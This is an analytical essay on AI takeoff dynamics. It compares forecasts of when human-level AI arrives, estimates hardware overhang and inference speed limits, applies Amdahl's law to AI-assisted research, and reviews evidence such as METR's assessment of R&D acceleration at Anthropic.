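| Panel of experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord | Could take over the world if it wanted to, and doubles the pace of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Kokotajlo (March) | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
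| Patel | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

The panel's milestone includes a limit on cost, and a majority of the panel's members must agree that AI has reached it. Both conditions could push the date later than when AI first has the underlying ability. But the differences in wording don't explain a gap of twenty years, since Patel's milestone is at least as demanding in most other ways.

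Some evidence suggests the panel's dates are too late. Its median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR measured slightly more than three hours in May, before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had been among the most pessimistic. Experts did better but still underestimated progress, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Errors over 18 months may not carry over to forecasts for the 2040s, especially if progress so far came from steps that were easy to speed up and the remaining steps are not.

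Patel argues for an early date largely on the grounds that such steps are few. The argument starts from the mathematics results, including an AI's solution in 88 hours of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems chosen in 2000. Patel argues that much of AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, with clear goals and known ideas that someone has to connect. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to an argument Patel attributes to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, people could have invented it two years before they did. If so, the delay came from searching for the right combination of ideas, not from waiting for an earlier discovery, and more or faster researchers could have shortened it.

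Results in AI research are harder to check than in mathematics, because the only sure test of a new training method is to train a large model with it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that researchers have many quicker measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it learns a new video game. These would shorten the wait for test results if results on small models carry over to large ones. But Epoch AI has evidence that some improvements reach their full value only at large scale, which suggests that small-model results often don't carry over completely.

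Patel also describes a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The gains from data came mainly from better methods of filtering it and generating it synthetically. Teams can test many filters at once, so this is some evidence that recent progress didn't depend on a long chain of discoveries. Improving synthetic data is more serial, because generating better data may require a better model.

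Erdil forecasts a later date mostly because of doubt about a software intelligence explosion. Erdil puts the chance of one within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. A shortage of compute or a serial bottleneck could prevent such an explosion.

Erdil, for example, puts only 10–20% on a fast hypothesis. Most of the chance of a very early arrival comes from that hypothesis, while the median of 2040 comes from everything else. Raising the weight on the fast hypothesis to 55% and changing nothing else would move the median to before 2030, because more than half of the total probability would then fall within three years.

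## How much spare hardware there would be and what it would buy

Once human-level AI exists, the speed of takeoff depends partly on how many copies developers can run and how fast each copy thinks. If one such AI needs R operations a second, and its developer has A operations a second available when it first works, the hardware overhang is A − R. The developer could run A/R copies at once.

Not everyone uses the term this way. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* comes closest, describing a situation where developers can divert large quantities of hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* is about new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than earlier ones. *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time, and suggests that the best candidate for its meaning is how quickly developers could scale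 up the largest training runs. That last meaning is useful for thinking about pauses in AI development.

The size of A depends on which chips the developer can get. Some may have become cheap while the software was still being developed. Others become available once the AI's training ends, and others belong to companies that might sell or rent them.

### Chips that got cheaper during the wait

Suppose the hardware for human-level AI becomes affordable ten years before the software is ready. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, it doubles five times during the wait, so the money that would have bought enough computing power for one AI now buys enough for 32.

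The two-year doubling time is a round number, and recent progress has been slightly faster. Epoch AI calculated the average performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. After inflation, it rose by 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years (90% range: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower trend, a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

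| Doubling time | Surplus after a ten-year delay | Surplus after a twenty-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (trend since the early 2010s) | 16 times | 256 times |
| 2.3 years (slow end of the range for 2023–2025) | 22 times | 470 times |
| 2 years (round number) | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.7 years (estimate for 2023–2025) | 54 times | 2,900 times |
| 1.4 years (fast end of the range) | 159 times | 25,000 times |

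Three years of data are a weak basis for forecasting ten or twenty years ahead. Performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as most spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The longer trend is probably more reliable for estimating the effect of a long delay, so a surplus of 16 to 54 times after ten years seems reasonable.

The chips also have to be available at those prices. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, notes in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than several years earlier. The price would usually have fallen, but demand had grown faster than supply.

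### Chips that have just finished training the AI

A developer that has trained an AI still has the computers it used. Suppose the training run took 10^28 operations over 100 days. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the leading company to finish a run of twice that size in early 2027. The number of copies that the same computers could run takes two steps to work out:

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster performs 10^28 / 8.64 million, or about 1.2 × 10^21, operations a second.
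2. If one AI needs 10^15 operations a second, the cluster can run about 1.2 million of them.

By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 10 trillion parameters could produce 50 tokens a second using 10^15 operations a second. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, likewise expected training hardware to be able to run millions of copies. But the number of copies depends on the assumed 10^15. If running the first human-level AI took a thousand times as much computation, the same cluster could run only about 1,200 copies.

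This surplus exists on the day training ends, whether that is in 2028 or 2060, so an early AI would have it too, contrary to the 2010 argument. The exception would be an AI that needs nearly as much compute to run for 100 days as it did to train. Today's models need far less compute to run for that long than to train.

Counting operations probably overstates the number of useful copies, because each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text two types of Nvidia chip, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, could produce with an open model of a trillion parameters. The estimate is 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million, a fortieth as much, for requests with 128,000. Copies doing research would often need long inputs, such as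 code and records of earlier experiments. They could avoid some of this slowdown by keeping the input in memory instead of processing it again for each request.

Developers would also use the chips to serve customers, run experiments and train the next model, among other things. Dean expected a leading company in 2027 to use only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, which he forecast would still be enough for 300,000 copies early in the year.

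### Chips that other companies own

A developer with a human-level AI could also try to buy or rent more hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. With the leading laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still less than half. A company with an eighth of the world's AI compute could therefore expand at most eightfold without waiting for new chips.

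Few of those chips were idle in 2026. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours, and Google's chief executive said the company was short of supply even as it expanded. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that Amazon had nearly sold out of access to its Trainium2 chips by April. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold.

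But a chip can be busy and still be available to someone who pays more. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one xAI data centre and all of another, which alone has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. That is at most about $50,000 a year for each H100. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, enough in principle to run one AI in the example above. Even if inefficiency in practice made it several times more expensive, a human-level AI researcher would cost much less than a person in the same job, and its developer could outbid most other users. Only a few sellers would have to agree, since Epoch AI found that five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

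New chips would take longer. Greenblatt and Mallen include in the overhang any factories that could switch to AI chips from other products, such as phone processors. AI made up only about 15% of the most advanced processor production when they wrote, so there seems to be plenty of processor capacity to convert, but AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, which left little to convert. According to CNAS, a new chip factory takes two to four years to build.

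The surplus from renting other companies' compute may shrink the longer AI takes to arrive, unlike the surplus from falling prices. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80% within five years, which would leave much less for them to rent from others.

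### More copies, faster copies or a larger model

The simplest use of spare computing power is to run more copies. A workforce of 1.2 million copies would be 1,200 times as large as that of a company with 1,000 human researchers. The thinking part of research would go only about 17 times as fast with λ at 0.4, the harsh value that Greenblatt used, and about 140 times as fast with the 0.7 that Greenblatt and Mallen use.

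If the same AI arrived ten years later and chips were by then 54 times as cost-effective, the same budget would run about 62 million copies instead of 1.2 million. The extra copies would make research about five times as fast if λ were 0.4, but no faster if each idea depended on the one before it.

Running fewer copies at higher speed avoids the loss from dividing the work. Dean compares two ways of running a 10-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected to exist by 2027. One runs 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. The other splits the model across groups of ten chips and runs only a few copies on each group, which gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The table compares the pace of thinking in each case with that of 1,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

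| | 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second | 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 19.8 million tokens a second | 1.35 million tokens a second |
| Pace if λ = 1 | 440 | 30 |
| Pace if λ = 0.6 | 39 | 30 |
| Pace if λ = 0.4 | 11 | 30 |
| Pace if extra copies don't help | 1 | 30 |

The fast copies produce 7% as much text in total, but they would do more research if λ were below about 0.56. Dean expected companies to choose a balance between speed and number of copies, then favour speed more in 2028 as extra copies became less useful.

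Third, developers could use the surplus to train a larger model. They usually increase a model's training data in proportion to its size, so training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. With 54 times the compute, they could train a model about seven times as large on seven times as much data. Each copy would take seven times as much compute to run, so the hardware could still run about seven times as many copies as before. The larger model might have better ideas, which could shorten a chain of research steps in a way that extra copies can't. But developers would first have to wait for another long training run, and larger models are generally slower.

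### What limits the speed of one copy

A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Spreading the parameters over more chips speeds this up because each chip has less to read, but the chips then have to exchange partial results at every layer.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out where the balance lies. In a simplified version of the model, which ignores limits on how much data the network between chips can carry, the time per token is

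2 × L × k × t × (√n − 1) + P / (n × B)

where n is the number of chips, L the number of layers, k the number of exchanges per layer (usually four), and t the time a signal takes between neighbouring chips, about a millionth of a second. P is the size of the parameters in bytes, and B is how many bytes a second each chip can read. The first term grows as chips are added and the second shrinks.

The next table applies this to an 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each. Each chip reads 3.6 trillion bytes a second, Dean's figure for the H100.

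| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 9.7 ms | 97 |
| 25 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 243 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 163 |
| 400 | 12.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 82 |

Adding chips beyond about 25 makes this model slower, though a better network layout would reduce the slowdown at 400 chips. In 2024, the fastest service running a model of this size on Nvidia hardware produced about 150 tokens a second, so the estimate is roughly right. In this example, doubling the speed of memory would cut the shortest possible time per token by only about a quarter, while halving the signal delay would cut it by about a third.

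Erdil's formula casts doubt on the fast option in Dean's forecast, which assumes that communication between the ten chips adds no time. If each signal were delayed by a millionth of a second, Dean's 250-layer model would need 4.3 milliseconds per token to exchange results and another 0.7 to read the parameters. Each fast copy would then produce about 200 tokens a second instead of 1,350, which is only four or five times as fast as a slow copy. Running 440,000 slow copies would be better unless λ were below about 0.24.

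Measurements from 2026 point to a similar limit. Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 test runs of the open model Kimi K2.5 and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which allows at most 200 steps a second even if one user has the whole machine. Developers can partly offset this delay with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one step. That roughly triples the output, to perhaps 600 tokens, or about 450 words, a second. If people think at about ten words a second, as Dean assumes, a model running at that speed would think about 45 times as fast as a person, provided it needed no more words to reach the same conclusion.

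Long documents add a separate wait before the first word of an answer. In a September 2026 test in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, this wait grew with the square of the input length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so doubling the text roughly quadrupled the wait. For Anthropic's Claude 5 models, it grew almost in proportion to the length.

Some developers may pay for special hardware to run models faster. The WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate made by Cerebras, can read its memory about 5,800 times as fast as an H100, but it holds only 44 billion bytes and costs $2–3 million. A 10-trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter would need at least 114 of them, costing roughly $230–340 million, plus more memory for the text it was working on. Shrinking the model may be cheaper. Dean expected companies to get better results from 2 trillion parameters at the end of 2027 than from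 10 trillion at the start of that year.

So a hardware overhang can easily multiply the number of AI researchers by a thousand, but it can't make each one think a thousand times as fast on hardware like that of 2026. This difference matters most if research is serial.

### A first AI that needs most of the hardware

The first human-level AI might be so inefficient that a single copy fills its developer's cluster, in which case takeoff would seem to have to wait for more chips. Yudkowsky considered this case in 2013 and couldn't rule it out, though he expected AI to depend more on algorithms than on large amounts of hardware. He argued that an AI with worse algorithms running on more hardware should gain more when someone improves the algorithms. Building a slow AI on a huge computer to gain time to react could therefore backfire, because each improvement would immediately run on all that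 hardware. He said he was generally uncertain about this.

Recent rates of progress give his reply some support. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms are getting three times as efficient each year. If that continued, a cluster that ran one copy at first could run nine after two years. Better chips alone would allow only about two copies for the same money. But the estimate for algorithms is based mainly on training, and the compute needed to run a model may fall faster or slower.

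*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. This is good evidence that far more efficient minds are physically possible. It doesn't show how many discoveries it would take to get from the first human-level AI to such a mind, or whether researchers must make them in order. Human developers would have had strong reasons to make the AI more efficient before it was finished, so they might already have made the easiest efficiency gains.

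### Whether a pause would build an overhang

Suppose governments ban training runs larger than today's for two years but let chip factories keep producing. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, there would be nine times as much when the ban ended, and a developer could go from a run of 10^28 operations to one of 9 × 10^28 in a single step. Without the ban, people would probably have seen intermediate-sized models first and had some time to adjust. Better algorithms developed in small experiments during the ban could make the jump even larger.

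This is a real drawback of pausing, but its size depends on whether chip production would continue. CNAS describes chip makers as wary of expanding too fast, since past booms ended in heavy losses when demand fell. A long ban on better models might scare off the investors who pay for new factories. A short ban would have less effect, because factories already under construction would probably still open, and people would still want chips to run existing models. A two-year pause could therefore create more overhang per year than a ten-year one.

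A pause also doesn't create more chips than there would have been without it. The danger is that when it ends, developers catch up too quickly with where they would have been. Serial steps would slow them somewhat, since a training run nine times the usual size still takes months.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject racing ahead to avoid an overhang, partly because they think racing wouldn't avoid one, since training leaves a large hardware surplus whenever it ends. They also doubt that a steady series of smarter AIs would teach people how to make AI safe. The supplement cites Soares's earlier argument that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, requires serial effort. If that is right, a pause provides more years in which one result can build on another, which extra money and staff can't do. People who favour gradual progress can answer that some of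 those results depend on studying more capable models, which a ban on training would prevent developers from building.

The jump at the end of a pause would be smaller if governments also limited chip production, an option Sandberg raised in 2010. By 2026 one company, TSMC, made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so governments would have had few factories to watch. But annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion, and the companies spending it would have had strong reasons to resist limits.

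## AI speeding up research before full automation

AI can speed up research long before it can do all the work. The overall speedup depends heavily on the parts that AI doesn't yet speed up.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers with many processors, and programmers now use a formula called Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

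speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 90 days of the work by a factor of 100. That work now takes 0.9 days and the other 10 days don't change, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is only about 9 times as fast.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
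| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

Accounting for Amdahl's law can push back the date in a forecast that relies on AI helping to build its successors. Suppose people working without AI would take ten years to fully automate AI research. AI makes each task it can do ten times as fast, and the share of such tasks rises steadily from zero to 100% as the research advances. A forecaster who averages the speed-ups of all the tasks would expect full automation in 2.6 years. Under Amdahl's law it takes 5.5 years, because the tasks AI can't yet do take up most of the time. The first half of the progress takes 3.9 years and the second half only 1.6, so a small speed-up early on doesn't mean it will stay small.

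### How AI 2027 counted on partial automation

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, includes a forecast of this kind. They estimated how long people would need for each stage of progress without help from AI or extra compute, and how much AI would speed up the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 critique, collects their median estimates. The last column below is calculated from the others, assuming the speed-up grows exponentially during each stage.

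| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up at start and end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 and 25 times | 4.1 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 and 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 and 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

With AI speeding up research, more than a century of human work takes under ten months. If a tenth of the work stayed at its old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, and the last two stages would take more than 11 years instead of less than six months.

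Only the first stage involves partial automation. AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, using 5% of its compute. If coding took half of researchers' time, making it 30 times as fast would make the whole job only 1.9 times as fast. To reach the fivefold speedup in the forecast, faster coding would also have to change what researchers do, for example by letting them run experiments that weren't worth programming before.

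Kokotajlo and Lifland's later AI Futures Model treats automation as more gradual. AI first takes over coding, then research judgement, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The model combines coding labour with compute for experiments, so faster coding brings diminishing returns if compute doesn't keep up. Better research judgement makes each experiment more valuable.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a way to estimate when coding would be fully automated. The method starts with an estimate of how many times as fast software engineers at leading companies work with AI, subtracts 1 to get the extra speed, and assumes that this extra keeps doubling at a steady rate. For example, if engineers work 3 times as fast and the extra speed doubles every six months, they will work 9 times as fast after a year and 33 times as fast after two. If AI couldn't help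 with 5% of coding, the figure would level off below 20. The method therefore relies on AI continuing to spread to the coding tasks it does badly, which early measurements can't confirm.

### Whether the slow steps stay slow

The 2025 critique lists many parts of AI research besides designing and running experiments, including cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Its author doubts that AI will speed all of them up at once. In an example from the comments on the critique, AI research consists of 200 activities. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly helps with the last ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, AI can speed up research at most 100-fold, well short of the 2,000-fold speedup in the forecast.

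The AI 2027 forecasters had already answered a similar objection. They imagined a case where running experiments takes half of researchers' time, and an AI chooses experiments very well but doesn't speed up running them. By Amdahl's law, instant choices would at most double the pace of research. But if the chosen experiments were also three times as informative, research would go up to six times as fast. Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work is fixed, and better choices can make some of it unnecessary. The critic agreed that this could help somewhat, but expected AI to learn to choose experiments well only after it had learned to carry them out, which would be too late to help much with the early stages.

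Greenblatt replied that the later milestones already include the hardest tasks. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job of the best human researcher, so by definition no important part is left for people. It also works much faster. If AI were only as good as people at the last 1% of the work but did it 30 times as fast, the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 100 times to 3,000. He added that a company could often move more labour to its bottlenecks.

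Moving workers to the slow step helps when that step can be split among more people. Suppose a team of ten spends half its time writing code and half checking it. If writing becomes instant and everyone switches to checking, the team finishes twice as much work in the same time. Amdahl's law already accounts for this switch, since it adds up the time each kind of work needs. If only five of the ten can check code, the team finishes no more than before until the others learn how. A single long training run gains little from extra people.

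Another reader suggested that Amdahl's law might favour AI. People are probably very slow at some part of research, and if AI happens to be good at that part, the work could take much less time than an estimate based on human speeds implies. The critic objected that the slowest step can still hold back the whole process. Both are right. If a step takes up 80% of people's research time, making it instant speeds up the work fivefold, but going beyond that requires AI to speed up the other 20% too.

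The critic largely accepted Greenblatt's point about definitions, so they then disagreed mainly about the period before full automation. If some research skills are much harder for AI than coding, getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher could take far more than 3.4 years of human work. Amdahl's law would then delay full automation without limiting the speed of thinking afterwards. Greenblatt thought compute could still limit progress after full automation. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets about ten times as much out of the same compute as the median employee, and that much better AI researchers might add another hundredfold gain. He thought AI 2027's speed-ups were too high but its human-only times were somewhat too long, and on balance he expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

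### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on partial automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

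METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence for this comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
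| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

The figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its own index shows, which would make the recent acceleration smaller. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

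METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

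Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The finding that matters most here therefore rests largely on METR's judgement. That judgement deserves considerable weight, because METR had good access and no payment at stake. But even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

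The speed-up surprised people who had studied the question. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They hadn't settled on an explanation, but their simplest one was that the steps AI couldn't yet do had held research back less than the model assumed.

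By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 1.7 times is possible even if more than half of the work hasn't become any faster. METR's measurement therefore can't show whether research is close to a limit of twice its original speed or could become 20 times as fast. METR also measured tasks with clear goals, which the work that is hardest for AI may lack.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up much more than overall progress. The calculation has several steps:

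1. Training compute grows at its usual rate, so software has to supply all the extra progress. At the rates Genewein and colleagues give, software accounts for 45% of progress. For the total to go 1.7 times as fast, software has to improve about 2.6 times as fast, since 0.55 + 0.45 × 2.6 is about 1.7.
2. Better software needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and only researchers speed up, their speed-up has to be the square of 2.6, or between six and seven times.
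3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

Using a slightly wider range for the second step, Cotra gets a speedup of 4 to 9 times, and estimates about 10 times after allowing for the third. This is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, and with a λ of 0.6, a company would need 46 times as many researchers to get the same speedup.

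If AI has made researchers ten times as fast, the parts of their job that it doesn't speed up can't have taken more than a tenth of their time. This fits poorly with Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led only 26% of research and development in August. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, researchers would have been only 1.35 times as fast. To reach ten times, people would have had to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast with AI's help. That is possible if AI writes nearly all the code and analyses most results, but the size of the required speedup suggests that Cotra's tenfold estimate may be high.

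Anthropic's employees report an even larger speed-up, of about 12 times, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI had improved enormously by late 2026, so the employees were surely faster than before, but their estimates are weak evidence of how much faster.

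METR's report was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. In the runs of their model where AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, the median arrival date was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this ruled out runs in which the speed-up was growing faster.

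Progress had earlier seemed to lag behind the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to 75%. By November, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons can both be right because the February review covered many things besides research speed.

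Partial automation also matters for safety rules, because a rule that took effect only once AI could do everything would not have applied during the acceleration of 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

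### More code than finished software

Several studies compare how much AI increases programmers' coding activity with how much more software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

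The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product. Huxiu's report on the study (2026) gives more detailed figures for the first two kinds of tool.

| | Code completion | Code completion and agents working alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Proposed changes (pull requests) | – | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The number of new apps also grew faster from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not increase in any of the four app stores studied. Most of the additional apps had almost no users. Some were probably poor, and people may have had trouble finding the good ones.

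Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI-written code and the human work that follows, such as reviewing, combining and distributing the code. This elasticity measures how easily more code can replace the human work. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, and higher values mean that one replaces the other more easily. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to a strict bottleneck. If code and later human work have equal weight in a standard production formula, and the human work stays the same, even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

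*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million records of code changes, tasks and meetings at 718 firms to compare firms that had adopted AI with firms that adopted it later. Agents made programmers more productive, but code reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. This extra review work is one reason firms' output rose by less than their coding did.

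A review queue can come from a shortage of reviewers rather than a serial bottleneck. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and can review 12. If AI doubles the number written to 20, the team finishes only 12, an increase of 20%, and the queue grows by 8 every week. The time needed to review one change is a serial step, but the team could clear the backlog by training more reviewers or letting AI do some of the reviews. So the gap between code written and code released shows that something after coding is slow, but not how long it would stay slow if firms reorganised.

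Much of the extra code may also have little value. In a May survey about AI use, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because AI can make people much faster at tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a programmer who builds ten rarely used tools in a day has produced a lot of code without advancing the main project.

It is hard to tell how much faster research goes when a laboratory writes more code. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic contributor added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) works out what this increase would mean for the speed of research if researchers used to spend half their time coding and the new code is as useful as the old.

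If research required code and other work in fixed proportions, an eightfold increase would be impossible. Instant coding would free half of researchers' time, letting them do twice as much other work, which would require only twice as much code. Kwa concludes that coding and other research work can partly substitute for each other.

| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | How much faster researchers are overall |
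|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes. If coding and other work are poor substitutes for each other, coding must have become extremely fast to produce so much code, which has freed a lot of researchers' time for other work. If they are good substitutes, coding has sped up less, but researchers now do more of it.

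Kwa's best guess, after allowing for possible problems with the data, is about 2.5 times. If AI uses nearly twice as many lines of code for the same job, a more cautious version of the calculation gives only 1.8 to 2.1 times. In Demirer and colleagues' study, agents raised the number of lines more than eightfold, almost the same as at Anthropic, but raised releases by only 20%. Releases are a poor measure of research, since a laboratory can use experimental code without releasing it, but the comparison still shows how little one can learn about the work by counting the lines of code that support it.

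Kwa's figure is also for coding alone and dates from several months before METR's assessment. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up in research and development equals the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55. Researchers working 2.5 times as fast would then make research and development about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its pace would require researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is much higher, partly because it also allows for the share of progress that comes from training compute and for ideas becoming harder to find.

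### What researchers expect to hold automation back

AI researchers often name compute as the main limit. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Limits on compute came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. One company researcher thought that data might limit how far self-improvement could go.

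Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with having them. Two of these thought the main difficulty was judging ideas, because AI can easily produce many. A doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. If so, AI will automate coding and experiments first, and choosing what to try will take up a growing share of the remaining time. One company researcher expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could evaluate their own answers well enough.

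People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers have seen unreleased models, but they also chose to work at companies betting on this path. The 182 people Field and colleagues invited were not a random sample, so the counts can't be generalized to the whole field. How often people mention a limit is also weak evidence of how much it would slow research.

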